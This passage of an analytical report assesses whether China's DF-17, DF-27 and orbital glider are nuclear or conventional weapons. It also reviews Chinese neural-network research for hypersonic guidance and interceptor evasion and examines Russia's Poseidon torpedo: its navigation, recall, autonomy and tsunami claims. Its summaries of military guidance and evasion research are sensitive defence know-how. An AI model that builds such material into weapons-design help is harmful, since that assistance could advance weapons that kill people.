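| DF-17 | Conventional | Conventional | Not counted as nuclear |
| DF-27 | No clear statement | Listed as conventional | Dual-capable, but perhaps for conventional use |
| Orbital glider of 2021 | Not a weapon | No specific entry; refers to "nuclear-armed" hypersonic technology in general | Discussed among nuclear delivery systems |

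SIPRI's June 2020 study is an outlier in calling the DF-17's glider dual-capable. The view was reasonable at the time, because even in 2022 the Pentagon wrote that the DF-17 was "primarily a conventional platform" but "may be equipped with nuclear warheads". Its later reports describe the missile only as conventional. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that nobody has substantiated the claim that the DF-17 has a nuclear role. They also warn that analysts of China's arsenal tend to build on one another's estimates until a guess looks like a consensus, and the claim that the DF-17 is dual-capable may be an example.

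Saalman's 2026 survey does not settle the matter either. It covers China's gliders in a chapter on "nuclear and nuclear-related" systems, but that category also includes imaging satellites and an unmanned boat, so a glider's inclusion is not evidence that it carries a nuclear warhead.

Erickson cites estimates that China has about seven conventional ballistic missiles for every nuclear one, which also makes a conventional DF-17 more likely. China might still be able to fit a nuclear warhead to the glider. But the official label, the Pentagon's retreat and the missile's regional targets all suggest a conventional weapon, so "conventional" is the right description until better evidence turns up.

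Whether the DF-27 has a nuclear role is less clear, and the Pentagon's 2025 report does not settle it. The report lists the DF-27 as a conventional missile, but that does not exclude a nuclear role, because the same list includes the DF-26, which the report describes as well suited to delivering a low-yield nuclear weapon. The report also leaves the DF-27 out of its list of fielded nuclear weapons, which EurAsian Times takes as confirmation that the missile is purely conventional. This omission is stronger evidence, but only about what China has fielded so far. Erickson, whose title calls the DF-27 a conventional missile, still counts it among the families with nuclear-capable variants.

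Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the DF-27 has a nuclear role because China's larger missiles can already deliver nuclear warheads at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, which would make a nuclear DF-27 somewhat redundant. Their argument is persuasive about range but less so about defences, since a glider could take a route that the larger missiles' warheads cannot. A 2020 Chinese military textbook, quoted by Erickson, gives some support for a conventional role. It predicted that conventional missiles capable of "rapid global precision attacks" would become an important part of major powers' arsenals. The textbook did not name the DF-27, but the missile fits the description well.

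The DF-27's anti-ship role also suggests a conventional weapon. To hit a moving ship with a conventional warhead, a glider needs working sensors in its last minutes, but at very high speed the air around it turns into a plasma that interferes with them. Erickson notes that such weapons may slow down near the target for this reason. A nuclear warhead could miss by more and still be effective, so a designer who wanted only a nuclear weapon would have less reason to give up speed. China could still build both versions, and the DF-27 is probably best described for now as a conventional missile with a possible nuclear variant.

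The evidence suggests that the orbital glider, by contrast, is meant to carry a nuclear warhead. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon wrote in 2024 that China was probably developing "advanced nuclear delivery systems", and gave a strategic glider and a fractional orbital system as examples. Cost also suggests a nuclear role, because a rocket big enough to reach orbit is an expensive way to deliver a few hundred kilograms of conventional explosive. The reported miss of nearly 40 kilometres is weak evidence of a nuclear role, because an error that large would make even a nuclear warhead useless against most targets. It shows only that the system was immature in 2021.

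No public evidence shows that China has deployed the orbital system. The opening pages of the ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) say only that China is among the countries developing "new, novel, or advanced delivery systems" that could strike the United States. Even deployment would not immediately reveal the system's payload, because China is thought to store nearly all its nuclear warheads separately from their missiles.

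## Chinese research on neural networks for hypersonic flight

Most of the public evidence about the software that steers China's gliders comes from Chinese technical journals. For a chapter in SIPRI's 2019 volume, Saalman reviewed more than 300 Chinese articles, building on a database of 3,000, and concluded that China was pursuing neural networks to make gliders more manoeuvrable and better at getting through missile defences. The research has continued and become more ambitious, but no public evidence shows that any Chinese missile in service has a neural network on board.

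### Why a glider is hard to control

A glider steers by moving fins or flaps, and the force that a given movement produces depends on the air around the craft. Roughly,

force ∝ ρv²

where ρ is the density of the air and v the speed. As Tracy and Wright's simulated glider slows from 6 to 3 kilometres per second, it sinks into air about eight times as dense, so the same fin movement produces about twice as much force late in the glide as at the start. An autopilot with fixed settings would be too sluggish early on or too violent later.

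The autopilot also has to respect limits on heat and load. *Coordinated Reentry Guidance with A\* and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Military Science and several universities, uses this relation for heating:

heating rate ∝ √ρ × v^3.15

Over the same stretch of the glide, heating falls to about a third of its starting value while the aerodynamic force doubles. Heat is therefore the main danger early in the glide, and structural load matters more later. At every speed, the craft must fly low enough for the air to hold it up but high enough not to overheat or break.

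Engineers know these forces only roughly. Wind tunnels cannot reproduce all the conditions of a long hypersonic flight, and heat can erode the craft's surface and change its shape. The craft's movements also affect one another, so a command to roll may swing the nose sideways. Saalman lists rapid change, uncertainty during the final dive and this kind of coupling among the problems Chinese researchers hoped to solve with neural networks.

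There is also little time to work out a new path in flight. A glider at 6 kilometres per second covers 60 kilometres during a ten-second calculation. Designers can avoid this problem by planning the path before launch, and Osborn (2026), in *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, a paper for the US Air University's China Aerospace Studies Institute, writes that they program much of a glider's manoeuvring in advance. But a glider on a preplanned path can't react to an interceptor that appears during the flight.

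### What classical control already does

An ordinary autopilot works by feedback. It compares the craft's actual angle with the intended one, moves the fins to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times a second. To cope with changing air, engineers store different settings for different speeds and altitudes. They can also add a disturbance estimator, which calculates

disturbance = measured motion − predicted motion

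so that the autopilot can cancel the difference. The estimator doesn't need to know whether the cause was a gust or a worn edge. Another technique, sliding mode control, pushes the craft firmly back whenever it strays from the intended motion. It tolerates large errors in the assumed forces as long as engineers know how large those errors can get.

For many classical methods, engineers can prove, under stated assumptions, that errors will shrink rather than grow. These methods are also still improving, so the standard neural networks have to beat is rising, even for speed of calculation. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Online reentry guidance algorithm based on trajectory analytical solutions*, propose using formulas for the glide path to generate steering commands faster and more accurately during flight.

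### What a neural network can take over

In the most modest designs, a classical controller still flies the craft, and a neural network helps it estimate what it cannot measure. Dai, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Adaptive Sliding Mode Control of Hypersonic Vehicle*, use a network to estimate unknown forces and correct its estimates during flight. They prove that the whole system is stable, and in simulation it follows commands better than traditional methods. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding Mode Active Disturbance Rejection Control for Hypersonic Vehicles*, estimate disturbances with a classical estimator and use learning only to adjust its settings.

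Both designs control speed and altitude separately. That normally requires an engine, so they probably suit a hypersonic cruise missile better than a glider, which can only trade one for the other. The Chinese literature uses "hypersonic vehicle" for both kinds of craft, so it is easy to mistake research on engines and powered flight for research on gliders.

A network can also replace a calculation that is too slow to run in flight. Wang, Ru and colleagues (2022) had a computer calculate many times in advance how to control a flexible craft whose fins can move only so far and so fast, then trained a network on the answers. The network gives a similar answer in a fraction of the time, but it also gives one in situations unlike any of its training examples, with no built-in indication that the answer may be unreliable.

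Other researchers let the network choose manoeuvres. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns to prefer those that score highly. *Contextual DRL-empowered integrated guidance and evasion approach for hypersonic glide vehicles* (Ren, Wang and Wu, 2026), from Beihang University in Beijing, describes a design that uses a learned policy to decide how to evade interceptors. An evasion formula turns three coefficients into the timing, direction and force of each manoeuvre, and classical guidance steers the craft to its target when no interceptor is near.

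The paper that Osborn examines has the same aim. Liang Jiang and colleagues at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics proposed in 2022 that a trained network could quickly compute commands for evading several interceptors. They argued that older methods fail because the glider has too little information about its opponents and too little computing power on board. A network helps with computing power, but the glider still cannot evade an interceptor it has not detected. A simulation can supply the interceptor's position, but a real glider would need a sensor or data link that works through the hot, electrically charged gas around it.

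*Coordinated Reentry Guidance* is a good example of how little of an "AI" system may involve machine learning. It concerns a glider that can change the sweep of its wings. A non-learning search method long used in robotics plans a route around no-fly zones, which the paper defines as areas to avoid because of air defences or political restrictions. A neural network sets the wing sweep, and a sliding mode controller steers the glider.

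In the most ambitious designs, called "end-to-end", a network takes in the state of the craft and outputs the control commands directly. *Attitude Control of High-speed Vehicles Based on Improved TD3 Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains such a network to hold a craft at the right angles during re-entry, partly by trial and error and partly by imitating expert control based on conventional theory. This implies that a conventional controller could already fly the simulated craft well enough to be worth imitating. *Integrated Guidance and Control of Flight Vehicles by Fusing Evolutionary Algorithms* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network both to choose the path and to move the fins.

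| Study | Institution | Task | Baseline | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Beijing Aerospace Automatic Control Institute | Hold the craft's angles during re-entry | None in the abstract | Accurate under 14 combinations of errors in the assumed parameters | Simulation |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Harbin Institute of Technology | Choose the path and move the fins | "Traditional control methods" | More accurate at the end of the flight; coped with aerodynamic errors of ±40% | Simulation |
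| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | Lanzhou and Xiamen universities of technology | Tune a disturbance estimator | Conventional version of the same controller | Faster response and better tracking | No flight reported |
| *Coordinated Reentry Guidance*, 2025 | Academy of Military Science, National University of Defense Technology, Beihang and others | Avoid no-fly zones and adjust the wings | A simpler route search | Route score 6.2% better; average range error of 0.26 km in randomised trials | Simulation |
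| Ren and colleagues, 2026 | Beihang University | Evade interceptors | None in the abstract | Judged effective; no success rate in the abstract | Simulation |

Tang and colleagues' baseline is the most informative because comparing a controller with its conventional version nearly isolates the effect of learning. A comparison with "traditional control methods" is harder to interpret, because those methods could be well tuned or poor. The 6.2 per cent improvement in *Coordinated Reentry Guidance* is not evidence for neural networks, because it comes from comparing two ways of searching for a route, neither of which learns.

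Chen and colleagues tested the network with aerodynamic errors of up to 40 per cent and starting errors of up to 300 metres in altitude and 200 metres per second in speed. An aerodynamic error of 40 per cent is large, and coping with it is a good sign. But they chose these ranges themselves, so the tests show only how the network handles errors its designers expected.

### How close the research has come to flight

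Chinese researchers have flown a neural controller, but on a craft much easier to control than a hypersonic vehicle. In *Intelligent flight control test of unmanned aerial vehicle*, Quan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network in simulation and then used it to control the elevator and thrust of a scaled-down model aeroplane in flight. Two of the authors work at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a state institution. The paper calls the flight a preliminary confirmation that the controller works, and describes lack of confidence in the "black box" network as the main obstacle to practical use.

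Moving a neural network from a simulator to a model aeroplane is hard because the network was trained on simulated airflow, which differs from real airflow in ways that nobody has fully measured. The gap is probably much wider for a hypersonic glider, whose real flights are rare and expensive, whereas engineers can land a model aeroplane that behaves oddly and fly it again the same afternoon.

There is one report of AI hardware in an actual hypersonic craft. Shephard Media's *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance* describes a 2024 paper by researchers from Dalian University of Technology and a Beijing engine institute, who said they had put a commercial Nvidia processor into a hypersonic vehicle and used it to improve the performance of a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving faster than sound. Gliders have no such engine, so the paper has little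 bearing on their guidance. It does weaken the objection that suitable hardware is lacking, although *High-efficiency Intelligent Computing System for Hypersonic Aircraft* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still treats fast computing with low energy use as a requirement designers need to meet.

### Attack and defence in the same journals

Saalman found that Chinese technical articles from around 2009 concentrated on countermeasures against gliders, which the United States was then planning. By 2019, most of the papers in the survey were about offensive craft, and Saalman found only one that explicitly focused on improving interception.

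That count probably understates the defensive work. Saalman's footnotes cite at least three papers about tracking gliders or predicting their paths, which are mainly problems for the defender. Xiong Jiajun, a co-author of one of those papers, later published on the same problem with Zhang Junbiao of the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan. Saalman's 2026 survey cites that academy's work as an example of AI for manoeuvring.

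Zhang's team tried to predict where an incoming glider would go, and published the work in the *Journal of Astronautics* in April 2022. Chen covered it for the South China Morning Post in *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI to predict course*. The defender usually doesn't know the glider's mass, shape or purpose. But the glider must obey the laws of physics, so the way it slows and turns contains clues to all three. The team's program removes noise from the tracking data, gives most weight to the latest and most important measurements, and calculates the most probable path for the rest of the flight.

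According to the South China Morning Post, the program produces a result within 15 seconds on a laptop and worked in simulated tests against weapons flying at up to Mach 12. The researchers said it could give an air defence system three minutes to respond. A glider at Mach 12 covers more than 600 kilometres in that time, so even a small error in the predicted turn could put the interceptor in the wrong place. A Beijing radar researcher told the newspaper that hot gas around the missile can also distort the radar and heat signals used for the prediction.

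The team's other work had the same purpose. In *Research on Maneuvering State Recognition Method of Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2022) wanted to recognise a glider's manoeuvres to support threat assessment and decisions about defence. A military programme for postgraduate research funded the work. At Harbin, Liang, Gao and Jing also use a neural network to predict paths in *Trajectory prediction algorithm based on maneuver analysis for hypersonic glide vehicles*, and they justify it by growing "defense demand". Chen Jianguo and colleagues designed their network for steering a hypersonic craft at Harbin too, so a paper's university is a poor guide to whether it is about attack or defence.

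Path prediction might help an attacker indirectly, since missile designers could test their own manoeuvres against it on the ground.

Two of Saalman's other inferences from the literature are also weak. In the 2019 chapter, Saalman argues that Chinese gliders are not just regional weapons, partly because over a third of the recent papers concern "near-space" vehicles and some pursue "global approximation". Neither phrase refers to range. Near space is the band of altitude from roughly 20 to 100 kilometres, and a glider on a medium-range missile such as the DF-17 flies through it too. "Global approximation" is a mathematical term meaning that a network approximates a function across all its inputs.

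Saalman also infers that the gliders have strong potential to carry a nuclear payload, because they are meant to defeat American missile defences. Saalman reports that conversations with Chinese generals and admirals reinforced this view. But conventional missiles have to get past defences too. A Chinese paper that Saalman quotes gives aircraft carrier groups as an example of a well-defended target, and China has built conventional missiles to attack them.

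### From papers to missiles

The strongest reason to think some of this research will reach a weapon is who is doing it. Wang and colleagues work at the Beijing Aerospace Automatic Control Institute, in a national laboratory for intelligent aerospace control, and published in the journal *Missiles and Space Vehicles*. The Academy of Military Science and the National University of Defense Technology belong to the Chinese military. Some of the funding also has a military purpose. *Towards Propulsion-Airframe Matched Flight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a defence-industry research programme among its funders, although it studies a craft with an engine. State funding alone is much weaker evidence, because the National Natural Science Foundation, which paid for Chen and colleagues' work, supports research in every branch of science.

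In October 2021, Chen's *China military researchers pinpoint AI for hypersonic weapons accuracy* reported a proposal by Xian Yong and Li Bangjie of the Rocket Force Engineering University, which belongs to China's missile force. When the hot gas around a glider blocks satellite signals, the glider has to estimate its position from motion sensors, each of which has slightly different errors. Xian and Li suggested that AI could write navigation software for each weapon during its flight, and they expected this to make position estimates 10 to 100 times more accurate. The article added that human controllers would have no idea how the weapon would behave after launch. That seems exaggerated, because correcting a position estimate does not involve choosing a new target. The researchers had not tested their proposal on a missile.

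*Agent-featured intelligent control technology 3.0* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a roadmap from the same Beijing institute as Wang and colleagues, is better evidence of how far the work has got. It describes the methods that China has flown. Recent ones include adaptive control and a disturbance estimator on the Long March 8 rocket, neither of which needs a neural network. The roadmap lists both end-to-end learned control and guidance that can outmanoeuvre an opponent among future directions. It may omit secret programmes, but four months later colleagues at the institute published the re-entry controller with results only from simulation, which is consistent with the roadmap.

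Even this roadmap is unreliable in places. It credits China's 2021 Mars landing partly to reinforcement learning, but cites an article about the orbiter's navigation and control. It also attributes a SpaceX landing to the technique without a citation. Engineers at a leading institute can evidently repeat loose claims about AI in their own field, so analysts should not assume that everything described in a technical journal happened.

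Another reason for doubt is that end-to-end networks are hard to certify. Before a missile force accepts an autopilot, engineers have to convince it that the craft will stay under control in conditions they have never tested. They can often prove this for a classical controller, but for an end-to-end network they mostly have simulations, which leave out whatever their makers did not know about. Small mistakes also matter more at hypersonic speeds, because a wrong angle can overheat the craft or break it up before the network can recover.

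Osborn is sceptical for related reasons, arguing that an AI system is only as good as its database and can fail when it meets something it has not learned to label. That describes image recognition better than reinforcement learning, which generates its own training data, according to a passage Osborn quotes from the Nanjing paper. A sounder objection is that this data comes from a simulator. Osborn also suggests that an interceptor could feed false information to the glider's network, a weakness that a path fixed before launch would not have.

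The evidence linking the Nanjing paper to a real missile is thin. Osborn sees a parallel between the paper and a 2025 article in the state-run *Global Times* that credits the DF-17 with "stronger defense penetrating capability", but accepts that this does not prove China has installed the technology. The parallel is weaker than Osborn allows, because the quoted passage does not mention AI and a glider is harder to intercept than an ordinary ballistic warhead even without a neural network. The passage also recalls the DF-17's debut at the 2019 parade, three years before the Nanjing paper appeared.

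Zhao (2025), in *Private firm enters missile production*, reports for China Daily that Lingkong Tianxing, a private company in Beijing, has started mass production of the YKJ-1000, a missile with a range of 1,300 kilometres. It carries a hypersonic glider that also has engines. An "intelligent" version, which would use AI to make decisions and coordinate several missiles, is still in development. The company's video shows real footage of a launch and a dive onto a desert target, but it uses animation to show the missile navigating autonomously and evading a fleet's defences. The company has a commercial incentive to advertise AI, so its statement that these features are not ready is fairly credible.

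China's gliders in service therefore most likely fly with classical or adaptive controllers. This is uncertain because a weapons programme would not publish a successful flight with a learned controller. If China does put a neural network into a glider, it will probably use the first one for a narrow task, such as tuning a disturbance estimator or replacing a slow calculation, so that a conventional controller can limit the harm from a bad output.

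## Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone

Poseidon is a giant torpedo powered by a small nuclear reactor. Russia intends to launch it from a submarine and send it across an ocean to destroy coastal targets. Its control software would have to work for days, compared with less than an hour for a glider's, and nobody could contact it for most of the voyage. It therefore needs autonomy more than any of the gliders do, though very little is public about its software.

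### From a leaked slide to a reactor test

The idea for Poseidon dates from the 1950s, when Soviet designers considered using a giant torpedo instead of missiles to deliver heavy warheads. This history comes from an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that the Chinese news site Phoenix published in translation as *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (凤凰网, 2026). Preliminary work on Poseidon began in the late 1980s or early 1990s at Rubin, a submarine design bureau in St Petersburg, and at a missile design centre. Prototype tests began in the mid-2000s, using a rescue ship and a submarine called Sarov.

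The submarine Sarov is good early evidence that the project was real. According to *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, an article on the submarine website Covert Shores, Sarov has a forward-facing hangar about 24 metres long, and Russia built it when money for submarines was scarce. It is hard to see why the navy would have paid for such a vessel except to test a very large torpedo.

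The public learned of the weapon in November 2015, when the Russian channel NTV showed a slide about a project called Status-6. According to the slide, the weapon was meant to destroy economic targets on an enemy's coast and leave wide areas too radioactive to use for a long time. The Pentagon listed Status-6 among Russia's nuclear delivery systems in February 2018, a few weeks before Putin announced the weapon.

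In that speech Putin said such vehicles could carry "either conventional or nuclear warheads", as quoted in PBH Network's *This Russian “Doomsday Machine” Is Reportedly Able To Trigger 300 Foot Waves* (2018). A conventional Poseidon would make little sense because it would be a very expensive way to deliver a few tonnes of explosive. Kristensen and colleagues describe the torpedo as nuclear-armed, and *DE* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, gives its main task as bringing a powerful nuclear warhead to the enemy's coast. Poseidon's payload is much less ambiguous than that of China's DF-27.

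Russia began underwater trials of Poseidon in December 2018, according to Kristensen and colleagues. It apparently aborted a test in November 2022, then ejected a mock-up from a submarine in January 2023 and may have held another test that June. The next known test took place on 28 October 2025, a week after Russia tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

Putin described the October test the next day to wounded soldiers at a Moscow hospital. He said the submarine had launched Poseidon with a booster engine, and the reactor had then started and run for "a certain amount of time", according to the translation in The War Zone's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). He said this was the first time, which implies that the reactor had not powered Poseidon in any earlier test. The Associated Press story *Putin says Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone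 was tested successfully*, carried by AM 590 The Answer, notes that he did not say where the test took place. He also gave no speed or distance, and his description is consistent with either a few minutes under nuclear power or a long voyage.

### Belgorod, Khabarovsk and the service date

Two submarines can carry Poseidon or soon will, reportedly with room for six torpedoes each. The navy received Belgorod, a lengthened and converted cruise-missile submarine, in July 2022. Khabarovsk is the first submarine that Russia designed to carry Poseidon. It uses the hull of the Borei class, Russia's newest ballistic missile submarines, but is shorter because it has no missile section (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*).

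Construction of the submarine Khabarovsk began in July 2014. The navy expected it in 2020, but the shipyard did not launch it until 1 November 2025. Russian military bloggers reported that it first went to sea, in the White Sea, on 17 August 2026. The shipyard published nothing about the voyage, but a photograph of the submarine at sea supports the reports, as does an account by the Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies, a Moscow think tank, cited in BlackSeaNews' *Росія добудувала субмарину «Хабаровськ», яку планують озброїти ядерними «посейдонами»*.

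Russia has begun at least one more submarine of the class, Orenburg. Kristensen and colleagues report that the navy planned to receive it by 2027. That now looks unrealistic. Nilsen writes that construction started only in 2025, and Khabarovsk took more than eleven years from the start of construction to launch. Belgorod and Khabarovsk will both be based in Kamchatka, on the Pacific.

Kristensen and colleagues judged that the torpedo itself was not yet operational in March 2026. On 26 July, Putin said it was in its "final stages" and moving towards combat duty, according to РИА Новости's *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026). In late October, the Russian weekly Аргументы и Факты announced in *Подлодка «Хабаровск» с носителем «Посейдона» войдет в состав ВМФ России* (2026) that the submarine Khabarovsk would join the fleet "in the near future". Izvestia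 was more cautious on the same day, expecting the submarine to be delivered in one or two years and the first Poseidons to go on duty in the ocean before 2030.

The slower estimate is more believable. Even the latest Borei submarine, the eighth of its kind, spent about a year in trials before the navy commissioned it. If Khabarovsk takes as long, it will enter service in the second half of 2027. Belgorod could carry an operational Poseidon sooner, but Izvestia's experts expect it to be used for the remaining tests.

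### Conflicting figures

Most published figures for Poseidon come from Russian officials or Russian media, and no outsider has measured any of them.

| Property | Reported figures |
|---|---|
| Length | 20 m (Izvestia); 24 m (Nilsen) |
| Diameter | 2 m (Izvestia) |
| Speed | 60–70 knots (Izvestia); 100 knots in early reports, later 70 (Covert Shores) |
| Greatest depth | 1,000 m (Nilsen; Covert Shores) |
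| Range | 10,000 km (Nilsen); almost unlimited (Izvestia) |
| Warhead | 100 megatons in early reports, later 2 (Covert Shores); possibly several megatons (Kristensen and colleagues) |

The two lengths may describe different things. The 24-metre figure matches the length of Sarov's hangar, which would need to be somewhat longer than a 20-metre torpedo.

The lower speeds are more plausible because the power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Travelling at 100 knots would take nearly three times as much power as travelling at 70. Some vehicles avoid most drag by travelling inside a bubble of gas, but Covert Shores points out that Poseidon has the wrong shape and propulsion for that.

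The warhead is Poseidon's least certain feature. After the 2015 leak, Russian media gave its yield as 100 megatons and said the bomb would contain cobalt to make the fallout last longer. Covert Shores calls this speculation. It also wrongly describes 2 megatons as very small by modern standards, when most strategic warheads today yield well under one megaton.

In October 2025 Putin said that Poseidon's warhead was much more powerful than Sarmat's. Sarmat carries several warheads, and he could have meant one of them or the full load. A two-megaton warhead would probably be more powerful than a single Sarmat warhead but less powerful than the full load.

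### Three to four days under water

Poseidon would take 90 hours to travel 10,000 kilometres at 60 knots (111 kilometres per hour), or 77 hours at 70 knots. The table also lists travel times for the roughly 6,600 kilometres from Kamchatka to Los Angeles, and for a slow, quiet approach at an assumed 10 knots.

| Speed | 10,000 km | Kamchatka to Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 22.5 days | 15 days |
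| 60 knots | 3.8 days | 2.5 days |
| 70 knots | 3.2 days | 2.1 days |
| 100 knots | 2.3 days | 1.5 days |

Navigation is difficult for Poseidon because satellite signals do not reach it under water. It has to rely on motion sensors, and an error of 0.1 per cent of the distance travelled would put it 10 kilometres off after a 10,000-kilometre ocean crossing. Many underwater vehicles limit such errors by bouncing sound off the seabed to measure their speed, but this usually works only within a few hundred metres of the bottom. A vehicle at a depth of 1,000 metres in mid-ocean is typically too far from the seabed for this method, with some three kilometres of water beneath it.

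Near the coast, Poseidon could compare the depth of the seabed with a stored map, much as a cruise missile compares ground heights. A large warhead also makes small navigation errors matter less. But the vehicle still has to avoid running aground, and it must cross the continental shelf, where the water is mostly less than 200 metres deep. The shelf off New York is more than 150 kilometres wide, so Poseidon would spend over an hour in shallow water before reaching the harbour.

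The continental shelf off California is much narrower. This may be one reason a Russian commentator considers the Pacific the ideal theatre for Poseidon, as Lenta.ru's *Ядерному «Посейдону» нашли идеальный ТВД* (2026) reports.

Poseidon is far too slow for a surprise attack on America's nuclear forces from across an ocean, because it would arrive days into a war, too late to stop them from launching. If launched from 500 kilometres away, it could hit a naval base or port in a little over four hours, and no rocket flame would warn the defender. It still could not reach the missile silos, which are far inland.

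Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert, told Izvestia that the weapon could also wait motionless in the ocean until it received a signal to start. A vehicle would need a buoyancy system to hover in mid-water, and Covert Shores found none in the leaked drawing. The article does list a variant called Skif that Russia would launch from the seabed, where a vehicle could rest without such a system.

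### Recalling a weapon from the deep

A recall order sent by radio would fade quickly in seawater. Its strength falls to about 37 per cent over a distance called the skin depth:

δ ≈ 503 / √(σf) metres

Here σ is the water's conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre, and f is the frequency in hertz. Lower frequencies reach deeper. Russia has a transmitter for submarines that works at 82 hertz, which gives a skin depth of 28 metres. At 1,000 metres the signal has passed through 36 skin depths and is about 4 × 10¹⁵ times weaker than at the surface, too weak for any receiver to pick out of the background noise.

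Sound travels much better through seawater than radio waves do, and would cross 10,000 kilometres of ocean in under two hours. It can carry a short code, but Poseidon would probably have to slow down to detect it over its own noise. Russia would also need a powerful underwater transmitter that had survived the war so far.

Designers could program the vehicle to slow down and rise at set times to receive orders. Each ascent would lengthen the voyage and give the defender a chance to find it. The vehicle would also need a way to distinguish a genuine recall order from a forged one, because an enemy who learned the recall code could turn every Poseidon around.

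The more important design choice is what Poseidon does if it receives no orders. During the Cold War, American bombers on alert would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an order to go on. If Poseidon followed that rule, destroying Russia's transmitters would stop it from attacking. A weapon meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack has to work even if those transmitters are destroyed, so its designers would be inclined to let it continue without orders. Russia has not said which rule it chose. The web address of Lenta.ru's *Атомная подлодка «Хабаровск»* (2026) includes a slogan about a strike that is "impossible to cancel", but this is not evidence of a design decision.

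Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but its flight leaves leaders almost no time to change their minds. With a Poseidon, two governments could agree on a ceasefire while the weapon was still two days from Los Angeles. If Russia could not contact the vehicle, it could only tell the Americans where to look, and its own estimate of the position might be poor. The extra time helps only if leaders can use it to stop the weapon, which weakens the argument that underwater drones would be safer because leaders could call them back.

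### What is known of AI on board

Saalman's 2020 article lists Poseidon among Russia's AI-enabled platforms. Official descriptions suggest that it is autonomous but do not mention machine learning. Российская газета calls it a "robotised torpedo". At the launch of the submarine Khabarovsk, the defence ministry spoke of underwater weapons "including robotic systems of various types", according to Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025). In Russian military usage, "robotic" can mean little more than "uncrewed".

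Poseidon needs some autonomy because no operator can help it hold its depth, correct its course, run its reactor or respond to faults during a voyage of several days. But engineers can write rules for all of these tasks. Torpedoes have steered themselves towards the sound of ships since the Second World War, and uncrewed Soviet radar satellites carried small reactors from the 1970s. Even choosing between several routes after detecting a hostile submarine would not necessarily require a neural network.

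Attacking ships would be a much better reason to use machine learning, because ships move, whereas a Poseidon aimed at a port needs no software to search for its target. Boltenkov told Izvestia that Poseidon could strike groups of warships. *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026), a report by the state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), attributes the same claim to the head of a Russian naval support organisation. An aircraft carrier moving at 30 knots can travel more than 4,000 kilometres while Poseidon crosses an ocean. The vehicle would have to launch from nearby, receive new information on the way, or search for the carrier itself and distinguish it from other ships. In the last case, a machine out of human contact would choose the target of a nuclear weapon. No public evidence shows that Russia has built such a system.

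Geopolitical Monitor, a commentary site, argues that there are no public signs of the navigation, communication and control systems that Poseidon would need, and therefore no evidence of autonomous planning. It is fair to say that there is no evidence of autonomous planning, but the lack of public signs is weak evidence that the systems don't exist, because most of the equipment would be inside the torpedo or the submarine, where outsiders couldn't see it. The site also described Poseidon as untested, which is no longer accurate.

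### The artificial tsunami

Russian media have said Poseidon could flood coasts with an enormous wave. PBH Network repeats a height of 300 feet (about 90 metres). The television presenter Dmitry Kiselyov put the height at up to 500 metres, according to *Tsunami bomb*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The Sputnik report says the "shock wave" can reach 200 metres. This presumably refers to the height of the water, since a shock wave that travelled only 200 metres would be very weak for a nuclear weapon.

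A rough energy calculation shows how far-fetched the highest figure is. A ring-shaped wave spreading from an explosion contains the energy

E = (ρgH²/8) × 2πr × w

where ρ is the density of seawater, g the acceleration due to gravity, H the wave's height, r its distance from the explosion and w its length from front to back. For a single wave 500 metres high and 5 kilometres long, 10 kilometres from the explosion, this comes to about 24 megatons. An explosion puts only a small share of its energy into waves. Even if that share were a generous 5 per cent, the warhead would need a yield of nearly 500 megatons, about ten times that of the largest bomb ever tested. By the same formula, a 2-megaton warhead would produce a wave of about 30 metres at that distance.

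The wave would also lose height quickly as it spread out and approached land. Waves generally break when their height reaches about four-fifths of the water's depth, so a 500-metre wave would already have broken before reaching a shelf 100 metres deep. Earthquake tsunamis behave differently because their waves are much longer. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake moved the seabed along more than 1,000 kilometres, which produced waves long enough to keep pushing water ashore for many minutes. An explosion disturbs an area only a few kilometres across.

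American researchers investigated such waves during the Cold War. *Water Waves from 10,000-lb High-Explosive Charges*, by Van Dorn and Montgomery, covers thirteen underwater explosions off California in 1961, with wave records for eight of them. A 2-megaton warhead is more than 400,000 times as powerful as one of those charges, so such experiments alone cannot establish what Poseidon would do. According to Trench Art's *No, Iran Can’t Trigger a Nuclear Tsunami That Wipes Out Israel*, the United States also collected data from nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1958, and the navy's research office compiled the results in a handbook in 1968.

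Greg Spriggs, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, called making a tsunami with an underwater explosion "a stupid waste of a perfectly good nuclear weapon" in Business Insider's *A physicist says blowing up nuclear weapons in the ocean*. An attacker who can get a warhead to a harbour can destroy the harbour with the blast itself.

The threat of contamination in the 2015 slide is much more realistic. An underwater nuclear explosion throws up radioactive spray that settles on everything nearby. After the American Baker test in 1946, with a yield of only about 23 kilotons, the navy could not clean most of the target ships and eventually sank many of them. How much of a city Poseidon would make uninhabitable depends on its unknown yield, the wind and how close to shore it explodes.

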